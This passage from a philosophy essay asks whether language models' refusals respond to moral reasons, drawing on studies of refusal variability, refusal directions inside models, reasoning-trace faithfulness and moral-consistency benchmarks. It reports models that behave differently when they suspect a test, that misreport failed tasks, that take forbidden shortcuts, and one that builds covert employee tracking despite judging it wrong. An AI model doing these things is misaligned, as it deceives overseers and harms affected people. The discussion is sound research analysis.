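| Weights with system prompt | Refused because of the instruction | Complied |
| One conversation | Refused because of the instruction, and perhaps earlier messages | Complied |
| Reasoning trace | Refused, if the trace led to the refusal | Complied, if the trace led to the design |
| Whole product | Refused | Refused because of the filter |

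When the filter blocks the design, only the product as a whole has refused. The model deserves no credit for the refusal and might even be blameworthy for the design, although nobody received it. Whether the product refused for a good reason depends on the filter. A filter that blocks every text containing "union" and "track" would also stop a union's request for a list of members who have agreed to appear on it, which suggests that the employees' rights had nothing to do with the first refusal. Some filters are language models themselves and may draw finer distinctions.

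It seems odd to say that a model refused a request when a filter deleted what it wrote, which is a reason to doubt that the filter counts as part of the model's own mechanism. Similarly, if an implant stopped a man's hand whenever he reached for someone else's wallet, we would not normally say that he resisted the temptation. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) raises a related problem for human agents by proposing a counterexample to guidance control that involves a chip against akrasia, or weakness of will.

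Testing the whole product is better when we want to know whether the people running the service control it. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), de Sio and van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory to intelligent systems under human control by adding two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to recognise and carry out human moral intentions, and "tracing" requires a link from its behaviour back to a person who understands and accepts how it makes decisions. A chat service with a good filter might meet both conditions. People would then control the service, but we would still have to ask what the model controls.

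### Seven refusals in ten runs

Suppose the same model, without the filter, receives the request in case 2 in ten fresh conversations. It refuses in seven and designs the system in three. The reasons are the same in every run, so the random draws must account for the difference.

It is more natural to attribute all ten runs to the same mechanism than to attribute the three compliant runs to a different one, because random draws are a normal part of how the model produces every answer, including the seven refusals. Black's potion, by contrast, causes a theft by bypassing Jones's deliberation. If all ten runs do come from the same mechanism, then on Fischer and Ravizza's theory the model has guidance control in all of them or in none. Similarly, a man who gives in to a temptation on three days out of ten doesn't lose control of himself on exactly those three days.

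It is harder to say whether the seven refusals show reactivity. Weak reactivity requires only one suitable scenario, and we seem to have seven, but the agent must do otherwise "for that reason". A weighted coin could produce the same record, and Fischer distinguishes the ability to do otherwise from the mere possibility that something else will happen through a random process.

To tell the difference, we need runs without that reason. Suppose we change the request so that the employees know about the list and have agreed to be on it, keep the wording as close as possible, and run it ten times. If the model again refuses seven times, secrecy and lack of consent made no difference. If it never refuses, they probably mattered, since a gap at least this large would arise by luck only about three times in a thousand if the true refusal rates were equal. We could conclude little from a fall from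 seven refusals to four, because luck would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

A simplified example shows how both chance and reasons can affect a model's response. The software draws one number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below 0.7. (Real software makes a draw for every token, although an early draw can settle the direction of the whole answer.) A draw of 0.85 leads to compliance. If the manager adds that he will have the union supporters beaten up, and this raises the threshold to 0.95, the same draw leads to a refusal. So even if we include the draw in the mechanism and hold it fixed, the compliant run came from a process that would have refused given a stronger reason. If the threshold stayed at 0.7 whatever the manager planned, his plans would never affect the outcome, and the seven refusals would be due to luck.

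A threshold that moves in this way is evidence that the reason affects the outcome. It doesn't settle whether the model recognises the reason as a reason, or whether sampling could ever amount to choice.

Variation between runs is common, at least in small models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with between 7 and 12 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every request 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the draws are). Another model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one classification. Requests as unsettled as the one in our example were less common. For about 7 to 12 per cent, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers fell into the same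 class.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always chooses the most probable token, between 5 and 12 per cent of requests still received mixed classifications over five runs. Small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic probably explain part of this variation, and inconsistency in the judging model explains another part. For one of the Qwen models, at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed classifications had received identical answers every time, so the judging model had classified the same text differently.

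Instability varied widely with the kind of request. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89 per cent of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 involving self-harm. Larsen suggests that instability is concentrated where the boundaries of harm are unclear. If so, chance has the most influence where the reasons are most debatable, and a thoughtful person might also waver over such cases. But the model's training may simply have given it clearer guidance about self-harm, and requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others. Tests that change the reasons while keeping the wording similar would help decide between these explanations.

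### Harm and refusal inside the model

A model refuses for a particular reason only if recognising that reason helps produce the refusal. A refusal may reliably depend on a fact in the request without meeting this condition. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, gives some evidence about whether a refusal meets it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the user's request, and again at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed markers that the software adds after the request. They looked especially at mistakes, where a model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the states grouped by harmfulness, so the states for harmful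 requests that the model went on to accept resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model went on to accept or refuse.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second grouping might only mean that the model had misjudged how harmful some requests were, so they intervened in the computation. They calculated a "harmfulness direction" from the average difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless requests, and a "refusal direction" in a similar way. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Pushing the model's state along either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request.

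To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" when a user wanted to make a cake. Pushing it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction did not.

The result for the refusal direction is less conclusive than it looks, because "No" is also a word people use to refuse. The model would have given this answer whether the push had left its judgment alone or had only made words of refusal more likely. A second example supports the explanation that the push made such words more likely. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model correctly answered "Certainly", but a push along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which here means that the request could not cause harm. One author accepted, in the comments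 on the online version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words of refusal directly.

These findings suggest an explanation of case 3, where the model declines to say how to kill a frozen process. When the models that Zhao and colleagues studied refused a harmless request, they still tended to represent it as harmless at the end of the request. The model in case 3 may likewise have represented the request as harmless and refused anyway, rather than mistaking it for a harmful one. It would then resemble the weak-willed shoplifter, because it would have recognised a good reason to help and failed to act on it.

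Refusal can also weaken while recognition of harm remains. *HARC* (2026) describes a form of fine-tuning that ties together the directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, which should make a model more likely to refuse when it recognizes harm.

A moral judgment can draw on more than harmfulness. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of a model's other moral information affects its refusals. The main experiment used OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as asking for help embezzling an employer's funds and asking for help handling them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's internal state from one request to the other and measured the effect on separate signals for refusal and moral judgment.

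Copying 16 directions that carry moral content reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the judgment signal, but only 24 per cent of the full effect on the refusal signal. With just 3 directions, the figures were 46 per cent for judgment and 27 per cent for refusal, so adding more moral content helped only with judgment. A single direction representing harm reproduced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that about three-quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo-3 lies outside the model's moral information.

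This is one small experiment on one model. It used only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the gap between the two signals includes zero. Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content reproduced 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgment, so its refusals seem to draw broadly on moral information. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was indeterminate.

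If the model in case 2 works as OLMo-3 seems to, its refusal may come mostly from a signal of harm, while its remark about employees' rights comes from moral information that had little influence on the refusal. The remark could still be true and a good reason to refuse. Similarly, a doorman might turn a boy away because he dislikes the boy's shoes, then point out that the boy is under age, which is a good reason but not the one he acted on.

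The implications of this for control depend on what we count as the mechanism. If we count only the part of the model that triggers refusals, the mechanism in OLMo-3 may be receptive to very few moral reasons, however many the rest of the model represents. If we count the whole computation behind the answer, the mechanism includes the information about employees' rights. The wider definition is closer to how we treat people, since we test a person's whole deliberation rather than the last nerve signals before they move.

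But the wider choice also needs justification. The manager who recognises the employees' rights and would stop only for a fine meets the conditions because both considerations are part of the same deliberation. For OLMo-3, we would need evidence that its moral information helps determine its answers. The 24 per cent effect is some evidence that it does, though part of that effect comes from the harm signal, which overlaps with the moral information. The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is considerably better.

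### Does the reasoning trace produce the answer?

A reasoning trace seems to offer an easier way to find out why a model refused, provided that the trace influences the answer and is faithful, meaning that it gives the considerations that led to the answer. If the model writes that the tracking system would violate the employees' rights and that it should therefore refuse, and then it refuses, the stated reason appears to have led to the refusal. But the trace could have influenced the refusal a great deal and still have left out something important.

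Some evidence suggests that traces influence refusals. In a small experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that arguments placed in the trace could change the decision in either direction. The model refused all seven harmless requests tested when the trace began by treating them as harmful. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) also reports that written reasoning interferes with simple attempts to steer refusal in a reasoning model, which suggests that the trace contributes to the decision. However, text supplied by an experimenter might affect a model differently from its own.

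Faithfulness is more doubtful. Sekatskaya describes research by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found what looks like an internal workspace in Claude models, where the model works through complex problems before it writes anything. In some experiments, this workspace represented the test scenario as "fake" or "fictional" before the model wrote any text. A trace could therefore discuss the employees' rights in detail without mentioning that the model had taken the request for a test. This would matter a lot in case 2, because a model that refuses only when it suspects a test is not refusing for the employees' sake. The rhyme about the rabbit is a simpler example, since the model represented the rhyming word before it wrote the line leading up to it.

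The trace is therefore best seen as one part of the process that produces the answer. People also think partly in words and can be wrong about why they acted, but we do not conclude from this that their conscious reasoning is irrelevant. Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism is whatever actually led to the act, which may differ from the agent's account.

Researchers should therefore hold fixed the way the model produces its trace, and let it write a new trace whenever the reasons change. If they told the model that the employees had agreed to the tracking, but kept the old trace, in which the model had argued that the employees knew nothing about it, they would mainly learn how the model handles a contradiction. If the model writes a new trace that takes the employees' agreement into account, and also changes its answer, that is better evidence of reasons-responsiveness than even a very persuasive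 trace from a single run.

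## Do models recognise moral reasons in an understandable pattern?

Language models recognise a wide range of moral reasons, but their judgments can change with the wording of a question or an irrelevant remark about a bad smell. Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity condition allows some irregularity, since it requires only an understandable pattern. Whether a model meets the condition depends on the kind of irregularities it shows. Critics of the theory would add that it matters whether those irregularities affect the model's recognition of the specific reason against the act.

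### Changing one fact by degrees

A buyer who would refuse a concert ticket at $5 million but buy it at $6 million doesn't seem to understand how a price counts against a purchase. We can test for the same failure in the model in case 1, which called secret tracking a violation of the employees' rights. In a series of new conversations, we describe the tracking system, change only the number of employees it covers, and ask whether their rights are a sufficient reason not to build it. If the model objects to tracking 5 employees but not 500, it shows the same failure as the buyer.

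We ask for a judgment rather than a design because receptivity concerns only recognition. We need to run each version many times because sampling can change the answer. The table gives invented counts of objections in 20 runs for three models.

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 employees, who have all agreed | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 employees, secretly | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 50 employees, secretly | 18 | 17 | 20 |
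| 500 employees, secretly | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| 500 employees, secretly, and the firm dismisses union supporters | 20 | 19 | 20 |

Model A's answers form a sensible series, because a fall from 18 to 17 could easily be chance, but Model B's fall from 17 to 4 is unlikely to be. Model C's answers are consistent, but it objects just as firmly when the employees have agreed, so its objections seem to have nothing to do with secrecy.

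Model B has not failed yet, because the imaginary interviewer would ask it to explain itself. It might answer that a list of five people singles them out, while a system for 500 would give the employer only totals for each shop. That would be a good answer if the request didn't specify whether the system scores employees individually. The experimenter should therefore state in every version that the system keeps a named score for each employee. If the objections still drop sharply at 500, it is hard to see how the model could explain the difference.

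Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues recommended tests of this general kind in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, they want each test question to come in many versions, some with morally relevant changes and others with irrelevant ones. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They also want versions in different formats, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short open reply.

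Their main worry is what they call the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model has probably read many discussions of workplace surveillance, and could repeat the usual verdict on case 1 without understanding why it is right. A graded series makes this harder, because few of those discussions will have gone through the same case at 5, 50 and 500 employees. It is still possible, because "more victims is worse" is an easy pattern to learn. A model that lacks this pattern has already failed the test, though whether learning it could amount to real understanding is a further question.

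### What models list and what they mention

The best evidence that models recognise many moral reasons comes from a dispute about *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests how models reason about moral dilemmas, not just which option they choose. Professional philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma that listed and weighted the points a good analysis should cover. Models then wrote open-ended analyses, and another model checked each one against the rubric point by point. Even strong models missed many of the points.

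Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers had to list what matters in a case, while the models had to discuss it. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and used the same judging model to check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' rubrics.

| Model | Score of its open-ended answers (%) | Philosophers' points in the model's rubric (%) |
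|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The gap makes sense because someone writing a rubric tries to include everything that might matter, while someone giving advice argues from a few considerations to a conclusion and may leave out a point they know perfectly well. The rubric is the fairer measure of receptivity, which depends on the reasons an agent can recognise, whether or not it chooses to mention them.

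Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' rubrics were too strict by the benchmark's own rules, under which a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 classified 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria as breaking this rule. After the rubrics were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to satisfy, but the original scores still look like a poor guide to what the models had missed.

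Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better on the rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the task is too easy to separate a good grasp of moral reasons from a passable one. The task also favours long lists, which are more likely to include the philosopher's points. In 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' rubrics seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made, across 11 models. Many of the models' extra points concerned how to frame the dilemma or connect reasons to a conclusion, which are not obviously moral considerations. But the models also raised deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers had not, while the philosophers raised it 23 times where the models had not.

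A second limitation is that the dilemmas make their moral features obvious. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise moral tests in general for this, and for rarely checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. Real requests are less explicit. The manager in case 1 could ask for an "engagement dashboard" that combines shift records with certain keywords from staff messages, without mentioning unions or secrecy. A model that recognises the employees' rights only when someone has named them is receptive to moral reasons in a rather narrow set of scenarios. It would be worth running the graded series on the dashboard request as well, and counting how often the model asks whether the employees know.

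Even so, the range of reasons in these rubrics easily meets the requirement that an agent recognise some moral reasons. It is much weaker evidence about the pattern, because each dilemma appeared in only one version.

### Picnics and bad smells

One way to look for a pattern is to change something that shouldn't matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant passages before moral questions. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The word "later" then introduced the moral scenario. The researchers used ten passages of each kind and thirty pictures, which generally had weaker effects than the passages.

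The main questions came from MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 of them the better action is clear, as when someone can help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues measured a model's probability of choosing the action that followed a common moral rule, such as "do not kill", over the one that broke it. After an unpleasant passage, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the rule-following action in these clear cases fell by more than 30 per cent on average.

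This figure is alarming, but it comes from one very small model and overstates the effect of emotion. Every kind of passage lowered Llama's score, including the pleasant ones, and the largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral passages in any model was only a little over 10 per cent. Most of Llama's fall therefore seems to have come from adding a passage of any kind. GPT-4.1, by far the largest of the four models tested, shifted significantly in the clear cases but not on two other sets of questions, which asked it to judge everyday behaviour and disputes from an online forum. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, became over 20 per cent more likely to call everyday behaviour wrong.

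Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them worse. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. One of Qwen's reasoning traces suggests a possible explanation. After a passage about a messy roommate, Qwen reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and behave accordingly. It was apparently predicting what a person in that situation would do, when the question was what to do. An interviewer could easily follow this reasoning, but predicting that an irritable person will ignore an injured stranger is different from judging whether the injury is a reason to stop. If this explanation is right, the experiment partly measured how easily a model slips from deciding what to do into predicting what someone would do.

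Models' descriptions of what matters in a case provide more encouraging evidence. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of eight models on 1,000 cases, each with morally irrelevant changes. The changes often altered how many moral features a model listed, but the content of the features stayed much the same. This stability is necessary for an understandable pattern but not sufficient, as Model C illustrates. A model could achieve it by listing "harm, fairness and honesty" in every case.

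### When "no" is the answer to both questions

Failure is harder to excuse when only the wording of a problem changes and the facts stay the same. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder ran four experiments on this, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the first experiment they gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in the cooperation problems. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias.

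The second experiment used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants. Most models, unlike the participants, were biased towards the word "no", so they reversed their advice when the question was phrased the opposite way. An abstract of the work, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports that both biases appeared again in a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and had 491 participants.

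These two biases differ in how much they threaten receptivity. Suppose we ask the model in case 1 whether the employer may track its staff secretly, then whether the employer should refrain from doing so, and it answers no both times. No set of values would make sense of both answers, because the employees' rights can't be a sufficient reason against secret tracking in one and not in the other. If a model did this often, its objection to secret tracking would show only that we had worded the question so that "no" counted as an objection.

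Omission bias is easier to understand. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer that your friend could put out of its misery. In one version the friend is waiting for your go-ahead, and in the other the friend will kill the deer unless you step in. Someone who does nothing in either version lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second. Their view may still be coherent, since they may simply think the decision isn't theirs to make. The same attitude looks worse in case 1. A model might advise one company not to switch on a secret tracking system, and advise another not to switch off the one it already has. This advice seems to reflect only a reluctance to interfere, with no weight given to the employees' rights.

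Lee and colleagues wrote 218 pairs of this kind and gave them to eight models. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Within a family, larger models did better. The share fell from 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 11 per cent with 70 billion, and from 55 to 30 per cent for Gemma 3. The dilemmas were unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those on which simulated adherents of different moral theories disagreed. The average across the models was about 30 per cent on these, but 17 per cent on a random sample of all the scenarios Lee and colleagues had written.

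The study's design is flawed for present purposes because inaction was always the answer "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would get the same score as one that tends to avoid intervening. A low score also doesn't show that a model is consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions in 23 per cent of pairs, which is no more consistent than choosing inaction in both. The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which a model favoured the same outcome twice, and Llama-3.1-70B did best on it, at 84 per cent.

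The fourth experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder suggests that the biases come from chatbot training. The version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the base version and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. Perhaps chatbot training adds a habit of answering cautiously, and the model recognises moral reasons in a more orderly pattern than its answers suggest. That would support the case for receptivity, but an interviewer sees only the answers, so a researcher who wants to claim that the recognition is intact needs other evidence.

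### Five lives against one

When we test a model with a graded series of numbers, we assume that it can weigh amounts of harm. It might instead have learned to avoid certain kinds of act, whatever the numbers. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by telling models which moral priorities to follow. They wrote 90 dilemmas and four ranked lists of rules. One list puts minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another puts avoiding direct physical harm to a human above minimising the number of humans harmed.

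They scored each model by the proportion of its choices that satisfied each rule, giving each rule more weight than all the rules below it combined. With three rules, for example, the weights could be 4, 2 and 1. They tested ten models, with between 4 and 26 billion parameters each, on the dilemmas both with and without a list. Without one, nine models' choices best fitted a ranking that puts avoiding direct harm first.

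Four of the dilemmas form a series. In each, the model is instructed to minimise the number of people harmed, and it can sacrifice one person to save five. The dilemmas differ in how that person would die.

| How the one person dies | What the models did |
|---|---|
| A lever diverts a runaway trolley towards them | All ten pulled the lever in over 90 per cent of runs |
| Someone pushes them in front of the trolley | Nine of ten held back in more than half of runs |
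| Someone throws them out of an overcrowded lifeboat | Compliance collapsed |
| A surgeon takes their organs | Compliance collapsed, and most models let the five patients die |

Singh and colleagues think the models have learned which outputs their training penalised, and that this overrides the stated priorities. They may be right, but we would also expect this series of answers from a decent person. Most people would pull the lever but would not take the organs, and many philosophers defend the distinction. If someone handed a surgeon a list of priorities that favoured killing a healthy patient, and he refused, we would not think him insensitive to reasons. Singh and colleagues measure controllability, their term for how far instructions can steer a model's moral choices. A model can lack controllability because it recognises a reason its instructions leave out.

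However, a trained aversion to words such as "organs" and "overboard" would produce the same series of answers. These dilemmas are also famous, so a model may have learned the standard verdicts along with the stories. Some of the less familiar results are harder to defend. In one dilemma, a model can push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. Command-R 7B pushed the worker despite instructions to put humans before robots, on the grounds that the robots could help with future rescues. This has the form of a reason, but it resembles the belief that the number six protects a ticket buyer from losing money. An interviewer could understand it but would not think it had much to do with reality.

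Within the ranking that starts with direct harm, nearly all the models satisfied the rule against direct harm, and they differed mainly on the rule about minimising the number of humans harmed. This bears directly on the graded test, because small models may be weakest at recognising reasons that depend on how many people are harmed. A model could object to secret tracking as a forbidden kind of act yet barely recognise that tracking 500 people is worse than tracking 5. This wouldn't matter in case 1, where harm to even five employees is a sufficient reason, but it would matter in a case where the harm becomes a sufficient reason only once it is large.

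### Tony's blind spot

A model might recognise most moral reasons but be unable to recognise the one that counts against a particular request. Todd and Tognazzini argue that Fischer and Ravizza's theory wrongly counts such agents as responsible. Their example is Tony, who slaps you across the face to amuse his friends. Tony sees anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he is unable to see your pain as a reason not to slap you. There is no possible scenario in which he acts from the same kind of mechanism and recognises that reason. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

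The theory seems to give the wrong result whether or not Tony's pattern of recognition is understandable. If it is, he has guidance control when he slaps you, and the theory holds him responsible, assuming he meets the other conditions. If it isn't, he lacks guidance control whenever he acts from this mechanism, so the theory implies that he isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain is a reason not to.

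Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. Fischer and Ravizza could say that receptivity is "all of a piece", as they say of reactivity, so that anyone who can recognise one sufficient reason can recognise them all. Tony's case would then be impossible. But critics already dislike this claim about reactivity, and it is even less plausible for receptivity, since people do seem to have blind spots.

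A more modest claim is that someone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the others of that type. If your friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim, but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, you would think he was being obstinate. Todd and Tognazzini find this claim appealing, but the philosopher Randolph Clarke pointed out to them that the same problem arises for whole types of reason. Tony could be unable to recognise pain in general as a reason, yet recognise every other type of reason. If pain were the only reason against the slap, he would have had no way to see what was wrong with it.

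Their preferred repair also requires the mechanism to be receptive to the actual reason. This means that in at least one possible scenario, the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps you and meets it when he slaps Jessica, which is the result we wanted.

A case like Tony's is less far-fetched for a model, because training covers some subjects and languages much more thoroughly than others. A model might recognise that secret surveillance is wrong in homes, schools and hospitals but not in warehouses, or in English but not in Welsh. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gives some evidence that language matters. It tested several models, including Llama 3, on dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that the same model's preferences varied with the language of the question. These models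 are old, and a difference in preferences isn't the same as failing to recognise a reason, but the result does show that we can't assume a model with good judgment in one language will have it in another.

Imagine that the manager in case 1 writes in Welsh, and the model sees nothing wrong with the design. We should first check whether it understood the request. If it misread the word for "secretly", it resembles John, who didn't know that Mary was on the treadmill, and its excuse falls under the epistemic condition. It resembles Tony, who knows that the slap will hurt, only if it can report that the employees don't know about the tracking and still doesn't treat this as a reason against the design.

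If the model really is like Tony, the two simpler repairs are poor ones, because they require us to infer from its good answers in English that it could have recognised the same reason in Welsh, which is what we are trying to find out. Under the third repair, we would test whether the model recognises the employees' rights in Welsh, in this kind of request. We would also avoid concluding that the model lacks control over what it does in English because of a defect that never arises there.

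But the third repair requires only one scenario, which may be too easy to find with a model. If we ran the Welsh request 50 times, the model might mention the employees' rights in two of the runs. Under a literal reading of the repair, it would then be receptive to the actual reason, even if both mentions were due to chance in sampling. A more sensible test is whether the model mentions their rights clearly more often when the tracking is secret than when the employees have agreed to it. We could also ask, in Welsh, whether anyone might object to the system. If the model answers this well, it has the capacity to recognise the reason but failed to use it, so its excuse is much weaker than Tony's.

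### How much irregularity is too much?

People need the leniency that Fischer and Ravizza allow. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passers-by less so. Some psychologists and philosophers dispute such findings, but few who accept them conclude that people in such situations aren't responsible for what they do. Shaw and colleagues take their results as a reason to shift moral responsibility from models to the people who build and use them. That may be the right policy, but the models' irregularity alone doesn't support it, since similar irregularity in people doesn't shift their responsibility to whoever shaped their surroundings.

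The comparison is limited because the effects differ in size. A smell that makes someone a little less likely to help leaves their grasp of the reasons mostly intact. When a passage about getting ready for work substantially lowers a model's chance of choosing to help the victim of a hit-and-run, I begin to doubt that the victim's injuries had much influence on its choice without the passage. Llama-3.2-3B seems to me a poor candidate for regular receptivity, and GPT-4.1 a considerably better one.

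The kind of irregularity matters at least as much as the amount. Wavering over debatable cases is compatible with a good grasp of reasons and may even be a sign of it. A reluctance to interfere is a moral outlook, though not always an attractive one. But a model that reverses its judgment because the question was phrased the other way round gives the interviewer nothing to understand. People make this mistake too, but when someone points it out they are usually embarrassed and withdraw one of the answers. A fair interview would give a model the same opportunity. If the model acknowledges the conflict and settles on the answer that fits its other judgments, the slip looks like carelessness. If it defends whichever answer it gave last, its judgments may not follow a pattern at all.

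By this standard, a capable model could have several quirks and still be regularly receptive to reasons against something as plainly wrong as secret tracking. The experiments on wording and distraction don't rule this out for larger models, and the rubrics make it likely that these models can at least identify the relevant considerations. None of these experiments varied a relevant fact by degrees while holding everything else fixed, so the most direct evidence is still missing, though it would be easy to collect.

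Todd and Tognazzini's extra condition makes the overall score less important, because a model could pass 99 graded series out of 100 and still be unable to recognise the one reason that counted against what it did. Case 1 provides some direct evidence on this point. Just before the manager asked for the design, the model said that secret tracking would violate the employees' rights. If that judgment was more than a reaction to the wording of the question, the model could recognise the reason that mattered.

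## Do models act on the reasons they recognise?

Language models sometimes recognise a good reason not to do something and do it anyway. How often this happens depends heavily on the model, its post-training and the kind of request. In case 1, the model writes that secret tracking would violate the employees' rights and then designs the system. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the model has no excuse if it could have acted on the reason it recognised, but philosophers disagree about what would show that it could.

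### The shoplifter and the addict

Someone who knowingly does wrong is in a different position from someone who can't see the wrong. Tony can't see your pain as a reason not to slap you, so he had no way to take it into account. The weak-willed shoplifter knew that stealing was wrong, and he would have put the goods back if a police officer had been beside him, so he was able to act on reasons not to steal. He is responsible under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, and hardly anyone would disagree. The model in case 1 resembles the shoplifter at least in that it stated the reason against the design just before producing it.

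But someone who fails to act on a reason may or may not have been able to act on it. Fischer and Ravizza describe an addict who takes a drug because he knows he can't resist the urge. He may see the reasons against taking it as clearly as the shoplifter sees the reasons against stealing, but Fischer and Ravizza don't hold him responsible for taking it if he isn't responsible for the addiction. Both men fail to act on a reason they recognise, but only the addict is unable to act on it. We can't tell from the transcript of case 1 which of them the model resembles.

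It may resemble neither. Weakness of will usually means acting against your own judgment about what you should do, all things considered. The model judged that the tracking would violate rights, which is not quite the same as judging that it should refuse. Perhaps it gave more weight to doing what the manager asked. A person who reasoned like that would be callous or servile rather than weak, and might deserve just as much blame. To find clear cases of a model acting against its own judgment, we need to ask it what someone in its position should do, and then put it in that position.

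### Judging Dana and being Dana

Reblitz-Richardson did this in *Principled Under Pressure* with 248 scenarios, including the one about Dana and the hospital's waiting times. The scenarios cover five kinds of pressure: to report success when a task has failed, to give in to a user who objects without new evidence, to take a forbidden shortcut, to favour one's own group, and to finish a task in a way that harms someone absent.

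In one conversation, the model read about Dana in the third person, gave its reasons, and then said which option she should choose. In another, it was told that it was Dana and had to reply with only the letter of an option. It did this 32 times. Reblitz-Richardson counted a judgment-action gap if the model had a stable judgment in favour of an acceptable option but broke the norm in most of the 32 runs.

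OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed a gap between its judgment and its action in 19 per cent of the scenarios with pressure. The rate over all such scenarios would be lower, because Reblitz-Richardson selected ones where the model's judgment was stable and it broke the norm fairly often. The model also showed a gap in 10 per cent of the matching scenarios without pressure, perhaps because it could reason before judging but not before acting. The pressure therefore explains only about half of the gap, and even that is uncertain, since the confidence interval for its effect runs from 0 to 19 percentage points.

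A second measure uses the probability that the model assigns to the norm-breaking option, which can reveal shifts too small to change a majority. Let a be this probability when the model acts and j the probability when it judges, and let a′ and j′ be the corresponding probabilities without the pressure. The part of the gap that comes from the pressure is then

E = (a − j) − (a′ − j′).

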